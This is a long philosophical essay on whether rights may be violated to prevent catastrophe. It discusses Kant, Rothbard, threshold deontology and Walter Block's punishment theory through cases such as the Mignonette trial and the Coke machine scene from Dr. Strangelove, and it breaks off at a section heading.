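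Rothbard has no reason to accept this exemption. If punishment is a debt to the victim, a debtor still owes it even if he was too frightened to think about it. Kant holds that punishment belongs to the state, but his argument is about penalties and gives no reason why the dead man's heirs should not claim damages.

The exemption also depends on the killer's fear for his own life. It does not protect someone who is safe on a hill above the flooded city and steals the boat to save the people below, because the threat of prison might well deter him. Kant's argument would thus excuse a man who kills to save himself but not a man who steals to save a million strangers. If the whole world were about to end, the thief would also face certain death and the argument would cover him, but Kant would still say that he had done wrong.

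Mertens finds the same combination of guilt and leniency in Kant's treatment of two other killings. In one, a mother kills her illegitimate baby out of shame. Kant thinks she deserves punishment but not death, partly because the child entered the state like smuggled goods and the law might ignore its destruction. This should trouble anyone who treats Kant as a guardian of the innocent, since nobody is more innocent than a newborn. A strict Kantian today has to reject the passage, and has good Kantian grounds for doing so, because Kant also says that every human being is born with a right to freedom.

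### The strict argument and its weak points

The case for allowing no exceptions rests less on these examples than on Kant's general account of right. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may treat another person merely as a means.
2. An act is right if it is compatible with everyone's freedom under a law that applies equally to all, whatever results the act has.
3. So force is right only when it stops someone from interfering with another person's rightful freedom.
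4. An innocent person is not interfering with anyone's rightful freedom.
5. So no amount of good makes it right to use force against an innocent person.

The rule against using people as means clearly forbids torturing a child because Martian blackmailers demand it, since the torturer needs the child. It is less clear that the rule forbids taking the boat, because you need the boat but not its owner, who is at most an obstacle. The man on the plank is likewise an obstacle to the swimmer rather than a tool. Kant answers that using my property without my consent interferes with my freedom and so wrongs me. That may be right, but it relies on the claim about equal freedom and on a theory of property.

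Some Kantians also doubt that respect for persons rules out every exception. Thomas Hill, writing about terrorism, accepts Kant's view that human beings have a dignity that cannot be priced or traded. He suggests asking what rules people would adopt together if they all respected one another's dignity. They might allow a rescue that puts some innocent hostages at risk of death, without thinking that the hostages' lives were worth less. An absolutist will reply that nobody asked the hostages for their consent.

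Kant's principle of equal freedom also leaves room for disagreement about exceptions. He says that questions of right concern only whether people's choices can coexist, not what each person hopes to gain. If you buy goods to resell, your profit has no bearing on whether the purchase was rightful. But a law that let anyone sink a boat to save a city, provided he paid for it afterwards, would also apply equally to everybody, so equality alone doesn't show that a law with no exceptions is better. Kant could object that this law makes an owner's control of his boat depend on other people's needs, which he treats as a matter of benevolence rather than right. This is his best reply, but it assumes that the owner's control should be complete.

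Kant does not limit force to people who are already interfering with others. He lets people compel their neighbours to join a state and lets the state tax the rich to feed the poor. He thinks both follow from his account of right, so he must understand interference more broadly than libertarians do. Limiting force in this way also raises a problem about innocent people. A man who unknowingly carries a deadly infection into a crowded market is blameless but endangers everyone there.

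Someone could accept all this about right and still reject the conclusion. Even if results do not determine whether an act is right, it does not follow that we must do what is right regardless of results. Kant fills the gap by saying that the duty to respect rights is unconditional, and that life without justice would have no value. But stealing one boat would not abolish justice, and if everyone dies, there will be no justice and no lives for it to make valuable. The remark about the value of life therefore gives no reason to let everyone die for the sake of one owner's right. A strict Kantian has to rely on the claim that the duty is unconditional, which is what Kant's critics dispute.

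### Why Kant was not a libertarian

If the strict argument succeeds, it shows that we may never violate rights. It does not show that people have the rights libertarians claim, and Kant's list of rights is quite different.

Kant denies self-ownership. He writes that a man is his own master but not his own property, and may not dispose of himself however he likes, because he is responsible to the humanity in his own person. For example, nobody can sell himself into slavery, because he would then no longer be a person who could make contracts.

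Kant also weakens the case for homesteading. He agrees that the first person to take possession of land may keep others off it, but before there is a state this ownership is only provisional. When I fence a meadow, I claim to place everyone else under a new duty. My will alone cannot bind my equals in this way. Only a common will that binds everyone, including me, can make the meadow fully mine. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, calls this the problem of unilateral choice and describes the argument from it as the most general one for political authority.

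Interpreters dispute what Kant's provisional rights amount to. Kant says that a "permissive law" lets people claim land before any state exists. Brecher's *Kant on Permissive Law* reports that, on the long-standing view, such laws permit what is otherwise forbidden, though other interpreters disagree. If the long-standing view is right, private property itself begins as an exception to a prohibition, which makes it awkward to use Kant's theory to support rights without exceptions.

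Kant says that people who cannot avoid living near others have a duty to enter a state, and may force each other to do so, because property is insecure and disputed without one. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, stress that only a legal order with a definite constitutional form fulfils this duty. Competing protection firms, such as Rothbard wanted, would leave each firm's customers subject to somebody else's private judgment. Kant also lets the state tax property owners to support the poor and care for abandoned children, and says that voluntary contributions are not enough. He reasons that owners depend on the state's protection, so they owe something towards keeping their fellow citizens alive. He even says that the people must put up with abuses of power that seem unbearable, because nobody can have a legal right to resist the highest legal authority.

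A Kantian libertarian therefore needs the extra premise that individuals can acquire full and final ownership of things by their own acts, without a state to confirm it or a duty to support one in return. Nozick's theory roughly follows this approach, combining Kant's rule against treating people merely as means with a theory of property that owes more to John Locke.

The libertarian's premise about property has some support. The rule that anyone may fence an unowned meadow treats people equally, and Kant's common will can look like a fiction. No actual agreement founded most states, and Kant tells subjects to obey the existing power whatever its origin. As Ripstein notes, people must make, apply and enforce the law, and each of them is making a choice too. The libertarian can ask why an official's choice should bind him when a neighbour's doesn't. Kant answers that the official acts for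 everyone under public rules, while the neighbour acts for himself. Whichever side is right, the libertarian has to defend the premise separately, because it doesn't follow from the rule against treating people merely as means.

### Could a Kantian state forbid something dangerous?

If public law determines the final form of rights to property and action, some restrictions that libertarians call violations are not violations for Kant. In the case of the power company that keeps its reservoir above the safety line, a Kantian legislature could set a maximum water level that binds every dam owner in the country. The law would define how far one party may go in endangering others, which no party can settle alone. It would not override the company's right for the sake of the people downstream.

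Kant gives the state several powers of this kind. The police look after public safety. Officials may require secret societies to disclose how they are organised, and they may search private houses in cases of necessity if a higher authority approves each search. When the state is in imminent danger, the sovereign may raise a forced loan, even if this departs from existing law. On that basis the mayor of the flooded city could perhaps requisition the boat and pay for it later, although a passer-by who took it without authority would still do wrong. The legislature could give the passer-by that authority by passing a law in advance that let any citizen use a boat in a flood.

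The same reasoning would apply to engineers who train a dangerous AI system. A public law requiring every developer to obtain a licence, or banning certain kinds of training, could be a matter of right rather than an exception to it. An absolutist who accepted Kant's state could support such a law without giving up absolutism, but a Rothbardian could not, because he rejects the state that would pass it.

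Kant does set limits on the sovereign, who may not decide for a people what it could not decide for itself. That test excludes hereditary privilege, among other things. In *Perpetual Peace* he also denies that weaker states may jointly attack a neighbour merely because it has grown powerful enough to be frightening. He argues that if they announced such a policy, the neighbour would strike first. But in *The Science of Right* he says that people without a common state need not wait for actual hostility before using force. The two passages are consistent if that force is meant to bring a threatening neighbour under shared law, not to destroy him. They suggest that a Kantian should respond to a frightening technology with common rules before considering an attack.

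Libertarians will still worry about how much a state can justify as "public safety". Kant also has the police deal with begging, noise and bad smells, because these offend public decency. And his state cannot meet every emergency without violating anyone's rights. It may tax people, inspect them and require them to serve in a war, even though they may well be killed. But if the Martians threatened to destroy the Earth unless the state tortured an innocent child, no law could make the torture right, and a strict Kantian would have to refuse.

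## Why refuse to set a threshold?

Many philosophers who share Kant's objection to using people as tools would still not let the Martians destroy the Earth. They hold the threshold view, usually called threshold deontology in academic writing. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would have the best results. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, a leading defender of thresholds, thinks you may not kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three others, but that you may, and perhaps must, when enough lives are at stake, as his critic Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

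In everyday life, threshold deontology hardly differs from absolutism, because its defenders set the threshold very high, as Cook (2017) points out in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Thomas Nagel suggested a threshold of fifty lives for killing an innocent person, and Moore doubted that Israeli security interrogators would ever face a real decision that justified torture. Alexander and Moore disagree about thresholds, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* they find only two plausible ways for a deontologist to deal with catastrophes, which are to set a threshold or to let the catastrophe happen. Absolutists therefore need a good reason for refusing to set a threshold.

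### No number is the right one

The most common reason is that any threshold would be arbitrary:

1. If a big enough disaster makes it permissible to violate a right, there is some number of deaths at which the violation stops being wrong.
2. Nobody can give a reason for choosing one number rather than another.
3. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.
4. So no disaster makes it permissible to violate a right.

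The philosopher Anthony Ellis argues in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* that thresholds are arbitrary. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. The murder is clearly wrong if they have one hostage, but people who believe in thresholds will probably say you may commit it if the terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board. The answer changes somewhere between one and 400, and Ellis asks why it changes at that number rather than another. Ten deaths are far worse than two, but that doesn't explain why the threshold should be ten. Ellis also rejects leaving the matter to a wise person's judgement, because judgement needs something to go on.

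He thinks there is no basis for setting a threshold because the wrongness of a murder and the number of lives it saves have no common unit. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, while the number of people saved is purely a consequence. It is hard to see how saving fifty lives could outweigh a murder if saving forty-nine could not.

Alexander's puzzles concern what happens near the threshold. Suppose it is 1,000 lives, and 999 miners are trapped underground. You can free them only by killing an innocent bystander, so you must leave them there. But if you lure one more person into the mine, you reach 1,000 and may kill the bystander. All 1,000 people then get out, but the bystander is dead and the person you lured in is no better off than if you had left him alone. It is also unclear how to count lives above the threshold. If 1,200 miners are trapped, may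 you kill 1,199 bystanders to free them, or does each new victim require another 1,000 lives?

Defenders of thresholds usually answer that a boundary can be real even if it is vague. No single hair makes the difference between a bald man and a hairy one, yet some men are plainly bald. Ellis accepts that the change from wrong to right might be gradual, but says that placing it somewhere between 50 and 60 is just as arbitrary as placing it at 57. General agreement tells us roughly where red turns into orange, but it can't settle where wrong turns into right, because in ethics we have to be able to ask whether everyone is mistaken.

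Cook is less worried about relying on agreement and would set thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's moral intuitions. Ellis is right that a popular number could still be wrong. But absolutists also appeal to intuition when they say that torturing a child is wrong, so they need to explain why intuition counts for nothing when most people would make an exception to save the world.

A better response to the miners comes from the debate about which beings have full moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* also rejects the reply that thresholds are merely vague, and argues that what matters is a being's distance from the threshold rather than which side it is on. If the same is true of disasters, killing the bystander is barely permissible if it saves 1,000 people and barely wrong if it saves 999. Luring in one more person would then make almost no difference to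 how justified the killing is. You could also refuse to count anyone you put in danger in order to reach the threshold.

Another reply is to use a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so you might lie, but not kill, to save one person. No single cut-off then has to cover every right. But this doesn't answer Ellis, who can still ask why the scale puts murder at fifty rather than sixty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what you do yourself. On Nagel's figure, for instance, you would count one murder you commit as about fifty deaths you fail to prevent.

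In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) denies that thresholds are a desperate addition to the theory. He argues that the more stringent obligation always takes priority. Usually that is the obligation not to kill, but when the stakes are high enough it is the obligation to prevent the disaster. He admits that "stringency" needs a definition that does not assume the answer, and Ellis's complaint remains fair until someone provides one.

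But someone who rejects thresholds as arbitrary could become a consequentialist instead of an absolutist, since a consequentialist will kill one person to save two and so has no arbitrary threshold either. Ellis finds it excessively hard to believe that nothing could ever justify breaking a moral rule, and prefers to keep a middle position between the two and accept some arbitrariness. Nobody has to locate the threshold exactly to know that eight billion deaths are beyond it, just as parents can know that a baby is too young to stay at home alone without knowing exactly when a child is old enough.

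Ellis's argument also works better for Kantians than for Rothbard. Ellis points out that we can judge excuses for speeding, such as driving a heart-attack patient to hospital on an empty road, because speed limits exist to protect life and limb. Rothbard derives rights from what people need to survive and flourish, so his rights have a purpose too, and he can't say that rights and survival have nothing in common.

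### The human race minus one

Libertarians often argue about thresholds using a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). A British officer has the code that would recall American bombers from a nuclear attack on Russia, but he has no change for the payphone, so he gets a soldier to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine. Walter Block (2010), in *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, thinks the soldier should shoot even if the machine's owner would have refused. He tries to reconcile this with the non-aggression principle by treating the principle as a rule about whom to punish.

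Block rejects Bryan Caplan's view that libertarianism is only a presumption. He asks, "How about the entire human race minus one? Minus two?" and predicts that libertarians would eventually violate rights for all sorts of good causes. His opponent Kris Borer goes further in *Risking Aggression* (2010), arguing that once libertarians accept one violation, "there is no logical limit to the violence that can be justified." If the owner resists, you may have to kill him, then anyone who defends him, and perhaps everyone except one survivor.

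The argument can be set out like this:

1. If you may violate a right to save any given number of people, you may violate it to save one fewer.
2. So if you may violate a right to save all of humanity, you may violate it to save one person.
3. If you may violate a right whenever that would save one person, rights give people very little protection.
4. So people who want rights to protect anyone must not violate them even to save all of humanity.

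By the same reasoning, a driver who may pass a school at twenty miles an hour may pass it at two hundred, because one extra mile an hour never makes the difference. Defenders of thresholds think that one fewer life does make the difference at some point, though they can't say exactly where. So the slope adds nothing, logically, to the argument about arbitrariness. Borer's claim is also too strong, because a rule that lets you damage property, but never kill, and only to prevent human extinction, has clear limits.

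The slippery slope argument is more interesting as a prediction about people. People who accept an exception for extinction would have to find each further case hard to refuse, down to causes such as cheaper housing, and courts and the duty to pay compensation would have to fail to stop them. People who had never accepted any exception would also have to resist later ones better, because otherwise refusing the first gains nothing.

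Borer's evidence is that minarchists, who want a state limited to police, courts and defence, have never managed to keep governments small. But governments can tax people and forbid competitors, so their growth is weak evidence of what would happen if a passer-by were allowed to break a vending machine and pay for it afterwards.

Courts have applied a rule much closer to that one. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's servant cast it off. The boat was wrecked and the family were hurt. Vermont's supreme court held that the danger gave them a right to use the dock, so they could sue the owner, and private ownership of docks has survived the ruling for more than a century.

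Philosophers can also accept some exceptions to rights without accepting them all. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that someone can accept a threshold for catastrophes without supporting the death penalty, even if executions deter murder. An execution is a deliberate killing and an unjustified punishment, so it is a different kind of wrong from failing to prevent a murder.

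Block himself gives people a way to limit exceptions to rights. He insists, against Borer, that murder is a worse violation than shoplifting, and a 100% tax worse than a 50% one. Someone who ranks violations this way can accept a small one that prevents extinction and reject a large one that prevents only a milder harm.

### Who decides that it is an emergency?

In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four people in a dinghy with two tins of turnips. After almost three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens. Parker was seventeen and already very ill. Dudley had suggested drawing lots, but another man objected, and nobody asked the boy. The three survivors ate his body, and a ship rescued them four days later.

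Dudley and Stephens pleaded necessity at their murder trial. Lord Coleridge rejected the plea, objecting in a passage that Rothbard quotes in Mises Daily that it leaves "him who is to profit by it to determine the necessity" that would justify the killing. Dudley decided that someone had to die and that it should be Parker, and he lived because of the killing.

Libertarians make the same objection to governments. Machan's warning about emergency powers draws on *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during each great crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank all the way back. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to fight Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the banks. The federal government still deducts income tax from most people's wages, a practice it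 began in 1943 to pay for the Second World War.

The two worries combine into one argument:

1. If an emergency can justify violating a right, someone must decide whether there is an emergency and who will bear the cost.
2. That person will often benefit from deciding that there is one.
3. People judge badly when they stand to benefit, and seldom give up the powers they gain.
4. So nobody may violate a right in an emergency.

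The premises are plausible, but they mainly support taking the decision away from people who benefit from it. A court could decide in advance when there is time, or afterwards when there isn't. Emergency laws could expire unless the legislature renews them. Drawing lots would have stopped Dudley from picking the weakest person in the boat. If the problem is that states abuse their powers, that is a reason to distrust states, but not much of a reason to stop one soldier from shooting a Coke machine.

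Absolutists also let people judge emergencies in which they have a stake. A man who shoots someone in self-defence decides for himself that he is under attack, and he benefits from being right. Rothbard even says, in a passage Borer quotes, that police may beat and torture a suspected murderer for information, provided that he turns out to be guilty. If they can't prove his guilt, the police are criminals. Rothbard trusts the threat of punishment to make them careful. He could treat taking the stranger's boat the same way. You would be acting lawfully if the city really was about to drown and nothing else would have plugged the gap, but you would be a thief if you were wrong.

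Rothbard refuses to do this because he thinks the boat's owner, unlike a murderer, has done nothing to forfeit his rights. That reason for treating the two cases differently doesn't depend on who judges. If an honest expert with nothing to gain confirmed that the city would drown, Rothbard would still consider taking the boat theft.

The outcome of the *Mignonette* case suggests another way to handle emergencies, which is to keep the rule against killing the innocent but show mercy to desperate people who break it. Coleridge admitted that judges must sometimes set standards they could not meet themselves, and the court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death even though they had been starving. The Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

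### Can anyone add up the losses?

Every threshold depends on adding up what different people stand to lose. Some absolutists deny that anyone can do this. Their argument develops Nozick's point that people lead separate lives:

1. Every loss is a loss to some particular person.
2. Nobody suffers the total of several people's losses.
3. So many deaths are not a greater loss than one.
4. So the number of people you would save can never justify violating a right.

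If the argument works, it solves an old puzzle for absolutists: if violating rights is so bad, why not violate one person's rights to prevent two other violations? Someone who denies that wrongs to different people add up can answer that two violations are no worse than one.

Rothbard and Borer belong to the Austrian school of economics, which reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Borer quotes Rothbard's claim that each person's preferences are only a ranking. I may prefer tea to coffee, but there is no unit for measuring how much, so I can't show that I gain more from the tea than you lose by going without it. Borer infers that nobody can show that violating a right increases total welfare, because the violator's gain and the victim's loss can't be added together.

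The argument has absurd results. In a famous example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can switch it onto a track where it will kill only one. Most people think you may switch it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if deaths don't add up, you have no reason to. Worse, if the trolley were heading for the one worker, you would have no reason not to switch it towards the five.

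Borer accepts a result at least as strange. He writes that, under the non-aggression principle, choosing between shooting the Coke machine and the end of the world is equivalent to choosing between torturing an innocent person and having your flower garden trampled. The principle forbids both the shooting and the torture, whatever happens if you refrain. He adds in a note that there would be a difference in terms of justice, and that sensible people will know which options others consider worse, but this doesn't amount to saying that those others are right.

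An Austrian economist can call extinction worse than a trampled garden if everyone, including the gardener, ranks extinction lower, because that doesn't require weighing one person's loss against another's. But if the gardener alone would rather see the world end than lose his tulips, the Austrian cannot say that eight billion deaths are worse than the gardener's loss.

The denial also causes trouble for libertarian courts. Block thinks they must punish murder far more harshly than shoplifting, even if some murder victim secretly wanted to die. A judge who sets penalties this way compares one victim's loss with another's. Block makes such comparisons himself. If ending rent control would somehow lead the government to blow up the Earth, he says, he would reluctantly keep rent control, because the destruction of the Earth is a far greater violation of rights.

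Absolutists would do better to admit that losses add up. They can say that a million deaths are much worse than one, but that each of us still has a personal duty not to violate rights, even to stop other people from violating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many deontologists should understand duties this way. This view explains why you may not pick one pocket to stop three other thefts, but not why the duty must hold even when the alternative is extinction, since a personal duty can still give way to something more important.

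### Should a good person even consider it?

The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe rejected this kind of weighing. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she wrote that someone who thinks, in advance, that having an innocent person executed might be worth considering "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. In his lifeboat chapter, Rothbard cites another of her pieces as a protest against the bizarre examples that moral philosophers use.

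Her complaint suggests an argument about character:

1. Good people rule some acts out completely, without weighing the benefits.
2. People who accept a threshold must be ready to weigh the benefits of any act.
3. So people who accept a threshold are worse people for it.
4. So we should not accept a threshold.

There is something right about refusing to set a threshold. If a husband tells his wife that he has worked out how much money he would betray her for, she has reason to be upset, even if the figure is a billion pounds. A politician who often wonders whether this week's crisis justifies torture is more dangerous than one who never does.

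The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Anscombe's position as rhetorical excess caused by impatience with the question, but her paper also gives arguments. Asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen-bomb war, she doubted that giving in to people who made such a demand would prevent the war. She also objected that invented cases allow only two choices, when real situations usually offer others. These arguments are useful against Martian blackmailers, who may not keep their word, but less so in a flood, where nobody is making demands and the boat really will plug the gap.

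Anscombe was also more forgiving of people who actually face the choice. She said that someone who considers the execution in that situation is only a normally tempted human being, while someone who leaves the question open beforehand has a corrupt mind. But legislators and engineers have to think about disasters beforehand, and few people think worse of a doctor who decides before an epidemic how to ration ventilators.

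A threshold also doesn't require constant calculation. Someone can never once wonder whether to kill an innocent person and still agree that it would be permissible if the survival of humanity depended on it. Most of us would not think a man especially good if he felt no inclination to take someone else's boat to save a drowning city.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, opposes torture but thinks appeals to what it does to the torturer's humanity are too unclear to be useful. These appeals also focus on the wrong person. If torturing the child is wrong, that is mainly because of what it does to the child.

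One way to avoid that mistake is to say that the benefit is tainted, and that perhaps we shouldn't want safety if someone got it for us by torture. *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, lists this among the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's suggestions for making sense of absolute rules. People who survived because of the child's suffering might well feel ashamed, but it would be odd for them to conclude that everyone, including their own children, should have died instead.

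### Absolute rights and laws without exceptions

People can consistently support a law with no exceptions and think that breaking it would sometimes be right. Many opponents of torture seem to hold this view. *Heaven*, an essay that asks what it means to call something absolutely wrong, notes that most writers who condemn torture would rarely accept it in practice, but that their reasoning could allow it. Henry Shue's 1978 essay, for example, concedes that torturing someone for information might in theory be justified.

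The arguments about slippery slopes and biased judges support laws without exceptions. They are about what people do once a rule has an exception, and if the evidence for them is good, legislators may be wise to write none. But they can't show that violating a right would be wrong in a case where nobody will abuse the precedent. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, makes a similar criticism of Waldron's defense of an absolute ban on torture. She says his arguments either depend on religious belief or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best results overall.

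The character argument mostly belongs with these too. It gives us a reason to raise children and train police officers to treat some acts as unthinkable. But it is circular as an argument that those acts are always wrong, because refusing to consider an act is admirable only if the act really is ruled out.

The two remaining arguments, from arbitrariness and from separate persons, are about rights themselves and don't apply to legislation. Ellis explains that legislators can choose an arbitrary number from a sensible range, because a law's purpose determines roughly where the number should be. Nobody thinks a voting age of eighteen is unjust merely because seventeen and a half would have done as well. Legislators also have to compare different people's losses whenever they decide how severely to punish one crime compared with another.

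Rothbard might welcome the arguments about law, since his theory is about law rather than personal morality. If slippery slopes and biased judges are reason enough for the law never to excuse taking a boat, he may not need another argument. But he derives rights from human nature, not from the good results of respecting them. A rule based on the bad results of exceptions has to change if someone designs an exception with good results.

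Those arguments are also weakest in the case of extinction. They depend on weighing one rescue now against all the later abuses that the exception might encourage. Those abuses could be worse than the loss of a single city, but if the rescue would save everyone, refusing it prevents later abuses only because nobody would be left to commit them.

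## May someone break the rule to save the world and accept punishment?

Walter Block, an economist at Loyola University New Orleans, looked for a way to keep the non-aggression principle (NAP) without letting everyone die. He thinks a person may violate someone's rights in order to save the world, provided she accepts punishment afterwards. Kris Borer replied that libertarians don't need this arrangement, and the two argued about it in the journal *Libertarian Papers* in 2010.

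### A parade, then a trial

Block (2010), in *Is There an “Anomalous” Section of the Laffer Curve?*, starts from a puzzle about taxes. The Laffer curve shows how much money a government collects at each tax rate. If rates are very high, cutting them can bring in more money, because people work and earn more. Block considers the state evil, so he welcomes the lower rate but regrets the extra revenue. He sees the same problem in legalising drugs, since the government could then tax them, and in ending the draft during the Vietnam War. Block thinks the draft shortened the war, because Americans turned against it once Ivy League graduates had to fight, and that a volunteer army would have killed Vietnamese people for longer.

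He then imagines that the American government will spend the extra revenue from a tax cut on attacking Mars, and that the Martians will respond by destroying the Earth. Some libertarians find out and can stop the tax cut, but by Block's standards that would be stealing from the taxpayers. He concludes that "justice though the heavens fall" can't be all there is to libertarianism.

Block's solution, which he calls punishment theory, treats the NAP as a rule about whom to punish. Libertarians, as libertarians, warn a would-be murderer that they will punish him if he goes ahead, instead of ordering him to stop. They may still condemn murder as moralists, but Block thinks only a credible threat of force stops people who ignore moral appeals, so he sees his theory as the best way to uphold the NAP.

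The libertarians who stop the tax cut are therefore both heroes and thieves. The world should give them a ticker-tape parade, and then the courts should punish them to the full extent of the law. Block expects them to welcome the punishment, because they still revere the rule they broke.

The soldier in *Dr. Strangelove* should likewise shoot the Coke machine and then pay for it. Block (2025), in *Rejoinder to Dominiak on Crime, Punishment, and Libertarianism*, sets out how to calculate what he would owe. A thief must return what he took, give the victim the same amount again, pay the costs of catching him, and compensate the victim for fright. For this last part, Block would make the thief play Russian roulette, with more bullets for worse crimes, though the victim may accept money instead. If the machine and its coins were worth $5,000, the soldier would owe $10,000. He would owe nothing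 for his capture if he turned himself in, and nothing for fright if the owner was asleep at home.

Block applies the theory to ordinary rescues too. He counts it as assault when a swimmer punches a struggling man unconscious to drag him ashore, and as kidnapping when a passer-by pulls someone off a bridge and holds him for a day to talk him out of suicide. Both rescuers must accept a penalty if the person they saved insists on it. Block admits that some people will rescue others only if they face no legal risk.

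The duty to accept punishment might also keep people who would violate rights to save the world from violating them for any good cause. Block (2015), in *Natural Rights, Human Rights, and Libertarianism*, contrasts his rescuers with people who support minimum wage laws or Social Security. These people mean well too, he says, but they would never agree that justice requires punishing them. Willingness to accept punishment is a useful test, since few politicians would go to prison for a housing policy, but plenty of assassins have been willing to die for a bad cause. Block adds that nobody objects to saving a drowning man, whereas minimum wage laws and Social Security are controversial. This distinction won't help someone who sees a disaster coming when most people don't.

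### Killing Joe

Block had already described a much harder case than a ruined Coke machine in *Libertarian Punishment Theory* (2009). Martians threaten to blow up the Earth unless somebody kills an innocent man named Joe. Block hopes that a hero will murder Joe. After a parade for the hero, Joe's heirs may exact the full punishment or forgive the killer, as in Rothbard's theory. In *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, Block says more bluntly that the hero "must himself be put to death, after he is thanked."

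Joe will die either way, because if nobody kills him he will die with the planet. The hero takes away only the time Joe has left before the Martians act. Block gives a similar case of a concentration camp guard who kills 99 prisoners because that is the only way to save the hundredth. Without him, all 100 would have died. Block argues that the prisoners, if asked beforehand, would have preferred a guard who gave each a 1% chance of living to one who gave them none. He would honour this guard and then let the heirs of the 99 punish him.

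The argument about what the prisoners would have chosen is good, but it weakens the case for punishing the guard. If each of them would have wanted him there, it is hard to see why their heirs should be able to have him executed. Joe is in a worse position than the prisoners because the Martians have named him, so he has no chance of being the one who lives. He might still volunteer, as people sometimes do for their families, but if he refuses, the hero is killing him against his will.

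Block also discusses a story in which Nazis tell a Jewish town to hand over one person for execution or see everyone killed. He thinks the head rabbi should give himself up or offer a volunteer. Borer agrees that someone may volunteer, but he points out that if nobody did, Block's theory would let the townspeople draw lots and hand over someone who was begging to live, as long as they punished themselves later.

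Some libertarians like the theory and still won't kill Joe. In *Reframing the Non-Aggression Principle*, the pseudonymous blogger bionicmosquito (2019) welcomes Block's idea because it stops people from mistaking the NAP for a complete moral code. But the blogger thinks killing Joe is wrong, and wouldn't trust anyone who made such a demand to keep his promise. The blogger compares the Martians to a thug who asks a parent which child he should kill. Block had by then written a series of posts called "Murder Is Always A Violation of the NAP, But It Is Not Always Wrong." So two people can agree completely about when to punish and still disagree about whether to kill Joe to save the world, because Block's libertarianism doesn't answer that question.

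### Why punish a hero?

Block himself raises the first objection to his theory and credits it to Matthew Block. After somebody saves the Earth, the Martians send a second message, threatening to destroy the planet after all if anyone harms the hero in the slightest.

Block concedes that he can't reconcile punishing the hero with saving humanity, so libertarians must now give up one or the other. In a footnote he chooses to keep the punishment and tell the Martians to "go take a hike", since justice though the heavens fall "can be put off only for so long." This choice is strange, because he would apparently let humanity die so that a court could punish Joe's killer, even though he wouldn't let it die to save Joe himself.

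He didn't need to concede so much. His own theory allows Joe's heirs to forgive the killer, and declining to press charges violates nobody's rights. The second message is a problem only if the heirs insist on punishment. Even then, another hero could lock the heirs up and accept a sentence for kidnapping. The Martians could defeat this too by extending their protection to the kidnapper, but they would have to keep adding to their threat.

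The philosopher David Gordon, whose history of these debates appeared earlier, raises an objection that is harder to answer. He asked Block why the person who shot the Coke machine should be punished at all if he is truly a hero. He compared Block to a utilitarian who refuses to count a sadist's pleasure. The refusal is decent, but nothing in utilitarianism explains it. Block replies that the hero violated the NAP. He admits that this isn't fully convincing, because violating the NAP was good in this case, but he still prefers it to saying that libertarians should disapprove of saving people.

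Compensation is a better answer for the Coke machine, because the soldier used one man's property for everyone's benefit and the owner shouldn't have to bear the cost alone. Frederick's hiker owes the cabin's owner amends for much the same reason. This justifies giving the owner of the Coke machine a new one, and perhaps something for his trouble. It doesn't justify making the soldier hand over a second machine, which Block counts as the penalty. It also doesn't justify an execution, which would give Joe nothing back.

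Block isn't always so strict, either. In *Libertarian Punishment Theory*, a man's clothes are on fire and a neighbour watering his lawn refuses to help, so a third man grabs the hose and puts out the flames. The neighbour demands $20 million for the water. Block says a private court would set the price, and doubts any judge would award so much. He also discusses an overseer in the television series *Roots* who secretly sides with the slaves but whips some of them to avoid discovery. Even if a slave refused to take the beating, Block thinks a court should at least treat the overseer's motive as a mitigating circumstance. A judge who reduces a sentence because the crime did some good could presumably reduce it a great deal for saving the world. Block's four-part penalty doesn't allow such reductions, since he likes that it would have courts apply the same objective measures to every offender.

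In "Block's Epicycle", a short post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan objects that the whole theory is a patch. Epicycles were small extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' paths so they could keep believing that everything revolved around the Earth. Caplan thinks every absolute moral theory has devastating counterexamples, except trivial theories such as "always do the right thing". Since Block admits that his theory fails against the second Martian message, Caplan asks why Block doesn't treat libertarianism as a presumption instead.

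The central idea is older than Block's Martian example, although he says that he concocted the theory. Rothbard had already separated the question of whether Smith should force his way into the lifeboat from whether Jones may prosecute him, and Block mainly adds the parade.

Caplan has a stronger case when he says that Block should switch. Block refuses because he fears a slippery slope, yet he also writes that a libertarian may oppose legalising drugs if the consequences are "great enough in terms of rights violations". So he, like Caplan, has to decide how great is great enough. They differ mainly over what happens afterwards. Block insists that the person who violated the right is a criminal, while someone who holds Caplan's view can say that she did nothing unjust and owes the owner at most compensation.

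### Borer's answer: it depends on the owner

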